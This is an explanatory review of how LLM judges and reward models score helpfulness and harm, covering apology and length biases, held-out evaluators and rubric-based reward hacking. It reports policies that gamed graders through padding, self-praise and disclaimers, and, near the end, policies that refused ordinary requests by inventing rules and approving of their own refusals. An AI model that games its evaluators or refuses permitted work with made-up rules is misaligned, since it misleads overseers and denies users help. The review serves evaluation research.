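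A 15-point effect is still large on a trade-off plot. Going from a 50% win rate to 65% equals a gain of about 108 Elo points, almost half the harmlessness gain that people gave Safe RLHF over three rounds of training. The order of the two responses had an even bigger effect, up to 29 points, but evaluators can mostly remove it by running each comparison in both orders. The effect of apologies has no equally simple fix. A panel of three judges with different biases was less sensitive to apologies than most single judges, but was still affected by them. All 11 judges date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may behave differently.

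Other changes of style can affect verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that changing the style of a model's output could raise a safety judge's error rate by up to 0.24. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues had a model write ten versions of each piece of regulated advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on their safety agreed only 78% of the time. Some of that disagreement may be justified, because some versions sounded more confident than others, and this could affect how safe the advice is. The same judge also called a response safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe for lack of warnings, which is harder to justify because neither version had any.

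### How phrasing can change the shape of a frontier

Safety training changes how a policy writes as well as which requests it will help with, and it usually makes refusals, apologies and warnings more common. The style also depends on the developer. Han and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni often gave short, explicit refusals, while Meta's Muse Spark tended to explain the danger and suggest something safer.

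A training reward can also depend on phrasing, separately from harm. In the advice conversations that Eshuijs and colleagues studied, the harm score explained 29% of the variation in the reward for users who wanted encouragement. Adding simple text features, such as cautious phrases and questions to the user, raised this to 48%. Training on such a reward could therefore make a policy sound less cautious and ask more questions, even if its advice were no more harmful.

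If a judge's recall and false-alarm rate (the share of harmless responses it flags) were the same for every policy, it would rank the policies correctly on harm and distort only the distances between them, provided it flagged harmful responses more often than harmless ones. But a judge that is sensitive to apologies may have lower recall for policies that apologise more. The figures below are invented, and the policies run from the least to the most apologetic.

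| Policy (invented) | Harmful, people | Judge's recall | Judge's false-alarm rate | Harmful, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 80% | 5% | 20.0% |
| Q | 10% | 60% | 2% | 7.8% |
| R | 10% | 40% | 1% | 4.9% |

The judge's total for P is exactly right, but it counts less than half of R's harm. Q and R are equally harmful, but R looks safer because its apologies make the judge miss more of the harm. If R is also less helpful than Q, then Q dominates R by human judgments, and nobody should choose R. By the judge's scores, both are on the frontier, and a developer could reasonably give up some helpfulness to get R. A judge like Command R, which marked apologetic responses down, could instead overstate R's harm.

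A validation study can easily miss a judge's reliance on apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people by detecting apologies alone. It would then fail on a policy that apologises but still helps with the harmful request.

None of these studies measured one judge's recall at several points along the same frontier, so the size of the effect is unknown. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on plain requests differed by 13 percentage points between two models, but those models came from different developers, and StrongREJECT had already flagged the responses. A direct test would need human labels for responses from both ends of a frontier, including responses the judge did not flag, and would calculate recall and false alarms separately for each policy.

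## How closely do automatic judges agree with people about helpfulness?

On ordinary requests, the better automatic judges pick the same response as people about two thirds to three quarters of the time. On safety prompts, agreement also depends on what "helpful" means, which probably explains much of the reversal between people and automatic scorers in the SafeDPO study.

### One request, three responses

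Suppose a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One response gives working instructions, a second says only that it can't help, and a third declines but suggests asking for guest access and lists some cheap data plans.

| Response | Did it do what the user asked? | Did it serve the user well? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for breaking in | Best | Worst |
| Bare refusal | Joint worst | Middle |
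| Refusal with alternatives | Joint worst | Best |

A rater who asks only the first question can't rank one refusal above the other. A rater who considers the user's wider interests may rank the instructions last, because following them could get the user into legal trouble.

Some automatic judges label a response a refusal even when it offers the user an alternative. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) instructs its judge to count a response as a refusal if it redirects the user to legal alternatives. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), a response that declined to write a mocking tweet but offered a respectful one got the same label as "Sorry, I can't help with that." A helpfulness measure built on such labels would give no credit for the alternative.

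OpenAI moved towards a wider view of helpfulness when it trained GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct helpfulness (doing the task) from indirect helpfulness (supporting the user's goals and well-being through good explanations and alternatives). Their helpfulness reward is high if a response does well on either. They multiply it by a safety score between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is.

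A reasoning model grades helpfulness from 1 to 4 in the evaluation. A bare refusal gets 1, general safety education 2, concrete alternatives 3 and a full answer 4. The model grades only safe responses, so the break-in instructions would get no helpfulness score.

Leaving out unsafe responses keeps harm from affecting the helpfulness score, but it means each policy's average covers different prompts. Suppose two policies both answer five harmless prompts perfectly. On five dangerous prompts, one gives unsafe answers and the other gives concrete alternatives. The unsafe policy averages 4.0 because only its harmless prompts count, while the safe policy averages 3.5 across all ten. Yuan and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting results separately for benign, ambiguous and malicious requests.

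A human evaluation also checked the grader's conclusions. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared two policies that had the same training except that the first was trained to refuse and the second to give as much safe help as possible. Reviewers found the second policy more helpful 53% of the time and the first 30%, and the rest were ties. They rated the two about equally safe (90% and 87%). The automatic grader had also favoured the second policy on helpfulness. People and the grader therefore agreed about which policy is more helpful, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed on individual responses.

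LLM judges may be too generous to refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that they rated refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favourably than users did. There was no such gap for refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of live data, so the judges don't overrate refusals in general. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that explanations raised users' satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but users were still more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. In that study the model refused because it was unable to answer, not for safety reasons, and a satisfied user has not necessarily been well served.

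### Agreement on ordinary requests

The usual argument for LLM judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which reported that strong judges such as GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

Later figures are mostly lower. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared research plans on each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the expert majority 75.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 73.9% of the time. Their kappas differed much more, at 0.44 and 0.27. These values imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini, presumably because Gemini's choices were more lopsided.

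On some tasks, people often disagree with each other, which leaves little consensus for a judge to match. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that a judge matched the majority of its human participants 72.0% of the time, while pairs of people agreed only 56.0% of the time. A majority is less noisy than one person, so these figures aren't directly comparable. If pairs agree 56% of the time on a two-way choice, a typical person would match a large majority at most about 67% of the time. The judge still does slightly better than that, but by much less than the 16-point gap between the reported figures.

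Adding more judges may not help. In the research-plan study, a majority vote of three judges agreed with the experts 69.2% of the time, less often than either GPT-5-Thinking or Gemini alone. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot responses that contain advertising, found that eight judges agreed only weakly with each other on helpfulness. Kappa between two judges was typically about 0.28 when the adverts were labelled and 0.16 when they weren't. Their majority vote was also less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences.

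### Ranking models is easier than ranking responses

A frontier compares whole policies, so a scorer can misjudge many individual responses and still rank the policies correctly. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well scorers judge individual responses and how well they rank models, using a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They calculated how often each scorer picked the answer that the user preferred, leaving out ties. They then ranked the 20 models by each scorer's choices and compared this ranking with the one from the votes.

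| Scorer | Single comparisons right | Rank correlation, 20 models | Right when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7% | 0.96 | 52.7% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 55.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 0.81 | 39.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 | 39.8% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 | 6.1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 54.5% |

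The Skywork model was barely better than chance on single comparisons but ranked the models almost as well as GPT-4o did. Eurus was right more often than Skywork on single comparisons but ranked the models much worse.

This can happen because errors unrelated to which model wrote the answer average out. Suppose people prefer policy A to policy B on 60% of prompts, and a scorer agrees with them 57% of the time, whichever policy they prefer. The scorer's win rate for A is 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.43, or 51.4%. A is still ahead, but it takes about 5,000 prompts for that lead to reach two standard errors, compared with 100 for the human votes. If the scorer's errors favour a particular model's style, more prompts won't remove them.

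Random errors also shrink the measured gap between policies, here from 10 points to 1.4. If the harm scorer is more accurate than the helpfulness judge, the plot will understate how much helpfulness is lost in making a policy safer.

The high rank correlations probably overstate how well the scorers would rank policies near a frontier. Those policies are usually much more alike than the 20 models in the comparison, which range from small open models to the leading ones of early 2024. The correlation also depends on the instructions given to the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.97 with one standard prompt and 0.85 with another, though its accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The researchers removed potentially harmful conversations, so the results may not carry over to safety prompts.

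Frick and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on single comparisons or rank correlation matters for training. They had nine reward models choose preferred responses for 8,000 prompts, used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices, and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Accuracy was the best predictor of which policies people preferred, and rank correlation had almost no predictive value. The policy trained on the Skywork model's choices scored 1173, no better than the untrained model's 1178, while the one trained on Athene-RM-70B's choices scored 1216. Frick, Li and colleagues write in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post about the benchmark, that accuracy may suit training and rank correlation may suit evaluation.

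So a scorer may rank policies well enough to serve as a plot axis but be a poor training signal, or the reverse. The evidence is limited to nine reward models, one base model and one training method, DPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the scorer than reinforcement learning does.

### Length and formatting

Always picking the longer answer matches nearly 60% of the human votes, so people tend to prefer longer answers. Some scorers exaggerate this preference. If the shorter answer won about 40% of the time, the table implies that Starling picked the longer answer roughly 72% of the time and GPT-4o roughly 66%. Nemotron picked it only about 49% of the time, less often than people did.

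Longer responses aren't more accurate, at least on tasks with a checkable result. Frick and colleagues also built pairs with one correct and one incorrect response to questions in mathematics, science, coding and similar subjects. The longer response was correct in only 46% of these pairs, and in 31% of the coding pairs.

Polished responses can mislead scorers in a similar way. Tanwar and Atanasova tested reward models on four sets of adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks helpful but doesn't follow the instruction. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons chose the better response 21% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Those trained only on harmlessness did so 64% to 74% of the time. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports confident errors by newer judges on pairs with misleading style.

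One way to control for style is to add terms for length and formatting, such as headings and lists, to the Bradley–Terry model. A language model then gets less credit for wins that those features could explain. When Frick and colleagues used style-controlled scores to measure the trained policies, a reward model's accuracy on human votes predicted the results slightly less well, but its accuracy on the correct-and-incorrect pairs predicted them as well as before. Some of the apparent agreement with people therefore seems to be agreement about style, though the small drop suggests that most of it isn't.

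Another approach is to train the scorer on data designed to remove such biases. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a reward model trained this way, agreed with only 59.1% of the human votes, slightly fewer than the length rule did. Yet people gave the policy trained on its choices a score of 1200, clearly above the untrained model, so low agreement with votes doesn't always mean that a scorer is bad.

Controlling for length is riskier on safety prompts. Offering alternatives makes a refusal both longer and more helpful, so a length adjustment could take away the credit it deserves for them. Without an adjustment, a scorer biased toward length could rate a long lecture as highly as a refusal that offers alternatives. A better check would compare refusals of similar length that do and don't offer something useful.

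### One scorer for both axes

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 reward models and LLM judges on about 17,000 pairs of responses from 49 kinds of request, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. GPT-4 labeled the pairs by grading each response against features it had listed for that request. On 200 sampled pairs, these labels matched human choices 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

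Among the ten best scorers, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, with a rank correlation of −0.57. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it's hard for one scorer to be good at both. For example, Eurus-RM-7B got 81.8% of helpfulness pairs right but 69.3% of harmlessness pairs, while Starling-RM-34B got 77.4% and 79.5%.

The negative correlation among the ten best scorers overall is weaker evidence than it looks, because picking the top ten tends to create one. A scorer that is mediocre on one aim can make the list only by being strong on the other. Across all 19 scorers, the published pair accuracies have a correlation of about +0.69, so scorers that are better at one aim are usually better at the other too.

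The correlation also depends on the type of test. For the ten scorers with the highest overall scores in the main results, it is about +0.08 on pairs but −0.67 on a harder test in which the scorer must rank the best response above each of several worse ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76.4% on harmlessness pairs but 51.8% on the harder test. Zhou and colleagues say that LLM judges sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of the judges' own safety policies, so part of the apparent trade-off may come from those verdicts.

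Tanwar and Atanasova ran a more controlled comparison. They trained each of six small language models as a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, or both, using three random seeds per combination, for a total of 54 reward models. The contrast was large on pairs from XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution and includes both prompts that a model should answer and prompts it should refuse.

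| Training data | Accuracy when answering is right | Accuracy when refusing is right |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Harmlessness | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |

The models trained on one aim mostly scored answers above refusals, or refusals above answers, whatever the request. Training on both aims helped a lot, but these models still scored the refusal higher in over a third of cases where answering was right. If such a model were used for the helpfulness axis, it would penalise a policy for answering harmless questions that merely sound alarming. Scores from the models trained on both aims were also clustered more closely around zero, which would make policies look more alike.

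Tanwar and Atanasova measured what combined training loses by taking the cases that at least one single-aim model got right and calculating the share that the combined model also got right. The average was 57% for helpfulness tasks and 62% for harmlessness tasks. The comparison sets a high standard, so these averages do not necessarily mean a large loss. If one model always prefers answering and another always prefers refusing, one of them is right in every case, and the measure equals the combined model's accuracy. That is nearly what happened on XSTest, where the measure was 68% when answering was right and 86% when refusing was right.

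The experiments inside the networks give better evidence of a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. About half the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other. Switching off these shared neurons in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the two single-aim models into the combined model tended to push it in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but had almost no effect on helpfulness tasks. The models were all small and learned from one dataset, so a larger one might separate the two aims better.

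## What does a held-out evaluator reveal?

A judge can agree well with people on a fixed set of responses and still be easy for a policy to exploit in training. A second scorer can help detect this. When Kim and colleagues rescored the finished Safe RLHF policy with a different reward model, its large lead in helpfulness disappeared. Running the same comparison throughout training can show roughly when the scores stopped tracking quality.

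A held-out evaluator is a scorer that the developer doesn't use to train the policy or choose a checkpoint. At regular intervals during training, the developer uses both this evaluator and the training scorer to rate the same responses from the current policy. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls, the later gains are probably illusory. Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold scores diverged this way, but the test can use any second scorer that doesn't share the training scorer's errors.

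### Reading the two curves

The curves rarely start at the same height, because some judges are stricter than others. The invented figures below show the share of responses that a training scorer and three possible held-out evaluators each rate as good.

| Checkpoint (invented) | Training scorer | Stricter evaluator | Less sensitive evaluator | Evaluator that turns down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
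| 2 | 60% | 40% | 44% | 46% |
| 3 | 70% | 50% | 48% | 42% |

A held-out evaluator that always scores 20 points lower than the training evaluator still measures the same progress in the policy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that such a constant bias shifts a curve but can't make it fall while the other rises. They therefore ignore the size of the gap and look for curves that move apart.

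The less sensitive evaluator's results are harder to interpret. The gap grows from 10 points to 22, which could mean that most of the training scorer's gain is illusory, but a noisy evaluator could produce the same pattern when the gain is real. The fall in the last evaluator's score is stronger evidence of an illusory gain, because neither constant strictness nor random error would cause it, provided the test set is large enough to rule out chance.

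Even a fall in the held-out score isn't conclusive because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the judge's own errors may change along with the policy. If the policy adopted a format that the judge unfairly disliked, the score would fall while the responses got better. The researchers therefore also examined the responses. Those from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which supports the judge's lower scores.

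*SeekJudge* (2026) gives real examples of a stable gap and a growing one, for AI agents that operate a computer. The second scorer was a set of rules that check whether the agent completed its task. The reward model OS-Themis passed 16.9 percentage points fewer attempts than the rules did at the start of training and 13.9 points fewer at the end. When CUAJudge was the reward model, the pass rate it measured rose by 30.1 points, but the pass rate under the rules rose by only 5.1. Rules like these need a checkable result, which most chat responses don't have, so the second scorer for those responses has to be another model or a person.

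### Two halves of one dataset

Bai and colleagues ran an early version of the test in their 2022 RLHF study. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. One model supplied the reward, and the other only scored the resulting policy. They repeated this with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores agreed closely early in training but always diverged later, with the model used for training giving the higher score. In the run they highlight, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples.

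Larger preference models were harder to exploit. Small policies trained against preference models of their own size eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter preference model.

Scores from two preference models don't share a zero point, so the researchers subtracted each model's mean score on a separate set of samples. This removes a constant difference between the curves but not a difference in scale. Scores for the same policies also improved more steeply under larger test models, so any gap between the curves can depend partly on which test model the researchers choose.

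A split like this reveals only the errors that differ between the halves. Suppose confident but wrong answers about tax won several comparisons in one half. The model trained on that half may learn to overrate such answers while the other doesn't, and the curves will separate if the policy exploits the error. The split can't expose a bias present throughout the dataset, and neither can the ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their two models may fail in similar ways.

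Both scorers also need to judge the same responses, or a difference between the responses can be mistaken for an error in the preference model. Bai and colleagues' preference model predicted larger Elo gains than the crowdworkers' choices gave, partly because it had scored single replies added to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers had held whole conversations with the policies. When the researchers ran the preference model on the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared.

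### A weak grader, a strong grader and a panel

Some developers now train models with rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on medical and science questions. They ran the training twice for each subject, once with GPT-4o mini as the grader and once with the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B.

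The held-out evaluator was a panel of three frontier judges from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the starting model's responses, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects. During training, the panel and the grader scored the same responses with the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores came from the grading.

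Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate to measure how much of the policy's apparent progress the panel rejected. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the grader credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint.

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

The example below is invented and covers a single response.

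| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Grader, previous checkpoint | Grader, now | Panel judges who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the condition | 4 | Not met | Not met | 0 of 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Gives doses for adults and children | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Lists three side effects | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10. The three judges unanimously reject only the criterion about doses, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The unanimity rule makes the measure conservative, since the rate would be 50% if a majority were enough to reject a criterion.

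Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against the weak grader in medicine, so the problem wasn't limited to a small policy.

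The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the level, because a poor grader makes mistakes even on responses that nobody has optimised. The rise may also occur because, once real progress slows, more of the new credits come from the grader changing its verdict at random on borderline criteria. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the panel's scores. In the weak-grader medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the grader's score kept rising.

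The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, inferred claims the answers never stated, or credited answers for being on topic when they lacked the required claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The weak-grader policy's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. They describe this as losing 25% of the gain, although the published scores imply about 19%. The strong-grader policy reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

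The panel is a better reference than the weak grader, but may be no better than the strong one. The researchers compared each judge's verdicts with labels from medical and science experts, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel's judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong grader about 80, and the weak grader 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. It's therefore hard to know which is right when the panel unanimously rejects a pass from the strong grader. The experts also labelled responses from older GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies.

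Running three frontier judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested a measure that doesn't use a judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. It tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak grader's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it wasn't useful for deciding when to stop.

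### The same judges without the rubric

So far, the panel had only checked whether responses met the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also had it judge, with and without the rubric, whether the final policy from the strong-grader medical run was better than the starting model. The judges preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

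The rubrics probably caused much of this reversal. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% went to avoiding errors and other faults. A policy can satisfy such a rubric by saying more. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims also rose.

The table shows the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the study's own medical prompts and for HealthBench.

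| Quality | Medical prompts, before | Medical prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The judges' instructions may partly explain the size of the reversal. The judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the starting model's shorter answers. People might have preferred the starting model by a smaller margin, but the study has no human ratings of these pairs.

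The result still matters for any axis with incomplete criteria. If a harmlessness rubric rewards warnings but doesn't penalise bad advice, a stronger judge using the same rubric will detect the warnings more accurately but still won't penalise the bad advice. Finding the missing criterion requires an evaluator with different instructions. In the HealthBench results, for example, the trained policy scored well above the starting model on the benchmark's own rubrics, but its overall rating fell slightly when the panel judged the same kind of response without those rubrics.

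### Flaws planted on purpose

Researchers don't know all of a real judge's biases or when a policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained the policy on the total and used the score without the bonus as the held-out curve.

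They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four such biases on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions. The curves separated in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which both the gap and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses became substantial. The odds ratio, taken from the first 60 steps, divides the odds of finding the feature in successful responses by the odds in unsuccessful ones, so a value above 1 means the feature tended to accompany success. The last column is the trained policy's score on a benchmark for its task.

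| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Separation, step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
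| Medical questions | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

The policies found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good behaviour. They had only six runs, but the pattern held when they changed the size of the bonus.

These runs also show that a short test can miss a flaw. The self-praise bonus was there from the first step, but a developer who stopped either run at step 400 would have seen no clear separation. The two runs in which the curves never separated may also have been too short to reveal a flaw. Agreement between the curves shows that the policy hasn't yet exploited a flaw the held-out evaluator can detect, but it might with longer training.

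Separation doesn't necessarily mean that training has made the policy worse than the starting model. Policies trained without any bonus scored 33.3 for instruction following and 47.4 for medical questions, and every policy that exploited a bias scored lower on the same benchmark. But two of the three policies that exploited a bias still scored slightly higher on the medical benchmark than the starting model, which scored 42.8.

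The experiment's held-out score was an unusually good check because it was designed to lack exactly the bias in the reward. Real evaluators are not guaranteed to lack that bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares pairs of responses, the self-praising instruction-following policy scored 10.5 and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

### Changing the criteria during training

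Yang and colleagues used the two-curve test to evaluate a remedy. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the grader and a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored responses to benchmark prompts outside the training data. With ordinary training, the 8-billion-parameter model's held-out score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the grader's score climbed to 72%. In science, the held-out score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

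Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random set of criteria from the reward at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion gets no reward when that criterion is removed. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average held-out score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what makes a good answer. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did even worse.

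Most settings had only one training run, although scores can vary considerably between runs. In the exception, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, two runs with half the criteria dropped scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The reported gain of 3 points comes from the first run, and the second shows no gain. The paper also reports that dropping similar criteria together adds 2.8 points in this setting, but that comparison uses the 23.1% run. The earlier pair of runs would have shown a loss of 1.1 points. The science results look more secure, since dropout helped at all three model sizes and at both of the main dropout rates.

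In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model's best held-out score was almost the same with dropout (31.5%) as without it (31.2%). A developer could therefore get a similar result by stopping ordinary training when that score peaks. But this would use the held-out judge to choose the checkpoint, so a fair plot would need a third scorer.

### From general quality to harm

These experiments mostly measured general quality, medical and scientific answers, or instruction following. Bai and colleagues' comparisons covered harmlessness, but their train and test curves show a single score for helpfulness and harmlessness together. A developer therefore can't use the exploitation rates, or the steps at which the curves separated, to predict when a harmlessness score will fail. The two-curve test should still work for harm, but the developer has to interpret the results differently.

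When 99% of responses are safe, a held-out harmless ratio can barely rise, while the mean score from a cost model can keep improving. The curves would then separate even if the policy weren't exploiting the cost model. Using the same unit for both scorers avoids this, and test prompts need to be hard enough that some responses still fail.

The damage may also appear on the helpfulness axis. Some of the evasive policies in Bai and colleagues' study recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A held-out harm evaluator would rate such replies as largely harmless, so its score might never fall. A developer therefore also needs a held-out evaluator for helpfulness or a direct measure of excessive caution. The judge in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides such a measure of caution. It is not used in training, and its instructions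 count needless refusals, short stock refusals and overly safe, unhelpful answers as reward hacking, but not correct refusals of risky requests.

The closest evidence about safety comes from the medical run with the strong grader. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that responses met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the safety rating the panel gave without the rubric fell from 5.76 to 5.61. A harmlessness axis based on those criteria would have shown a large improvement that did not appear in the panel's ratings.

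Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a policy might learn this kind of shortcut early. Disclaimers and apologies often appear in safe responses, so training for safety would reinforce them even if the judge were unbiased. If the held-out judge also overrates them, both curves will rise and the test will not detect the problem.

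## When is a held-out evaluator misled too?

The two-curve test misses the problem when a policy finds responses that both the training scorer and the held-out evaluator overrate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which policies learned to refuse ordinary requests and strong judges gave the refusals high scores.

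### Refusals that fooled two judges

The researchers, from Meta and Yale, used the same basic design as Gao and colleagues, with an LLM judge in place of the gold reward model. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It scored responses from 0 to 9, mainly for how closely they followed the user's instruction, then for helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and similar qualities. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

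Some of the smaller judges gave a score straight away. Others, the reasoning judges, were trained first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then to match its scores through reinforcement learning. Each judge supplied the reward for training three small chat models for up to 1,200 steps. The training judge and the gold judge both scored the resulting policies on test prompts.

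Most policies trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually got its maximum score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. Policies trained against a reasoning judge with 4 or 8 billion parameters had rising scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. This would count as a success on the two-curve test.

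Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 responses from these policies and found the same strategy throughout. The policies refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on habits that lead to success, justified each refusal with a rule invented to fit the request, and added comments approving of the refusal. In the example printed in the paper, the gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the response a 9. The judge's instructions already called for very low marks for responses written to get a high score, and several further changes to the instructions didn't help.

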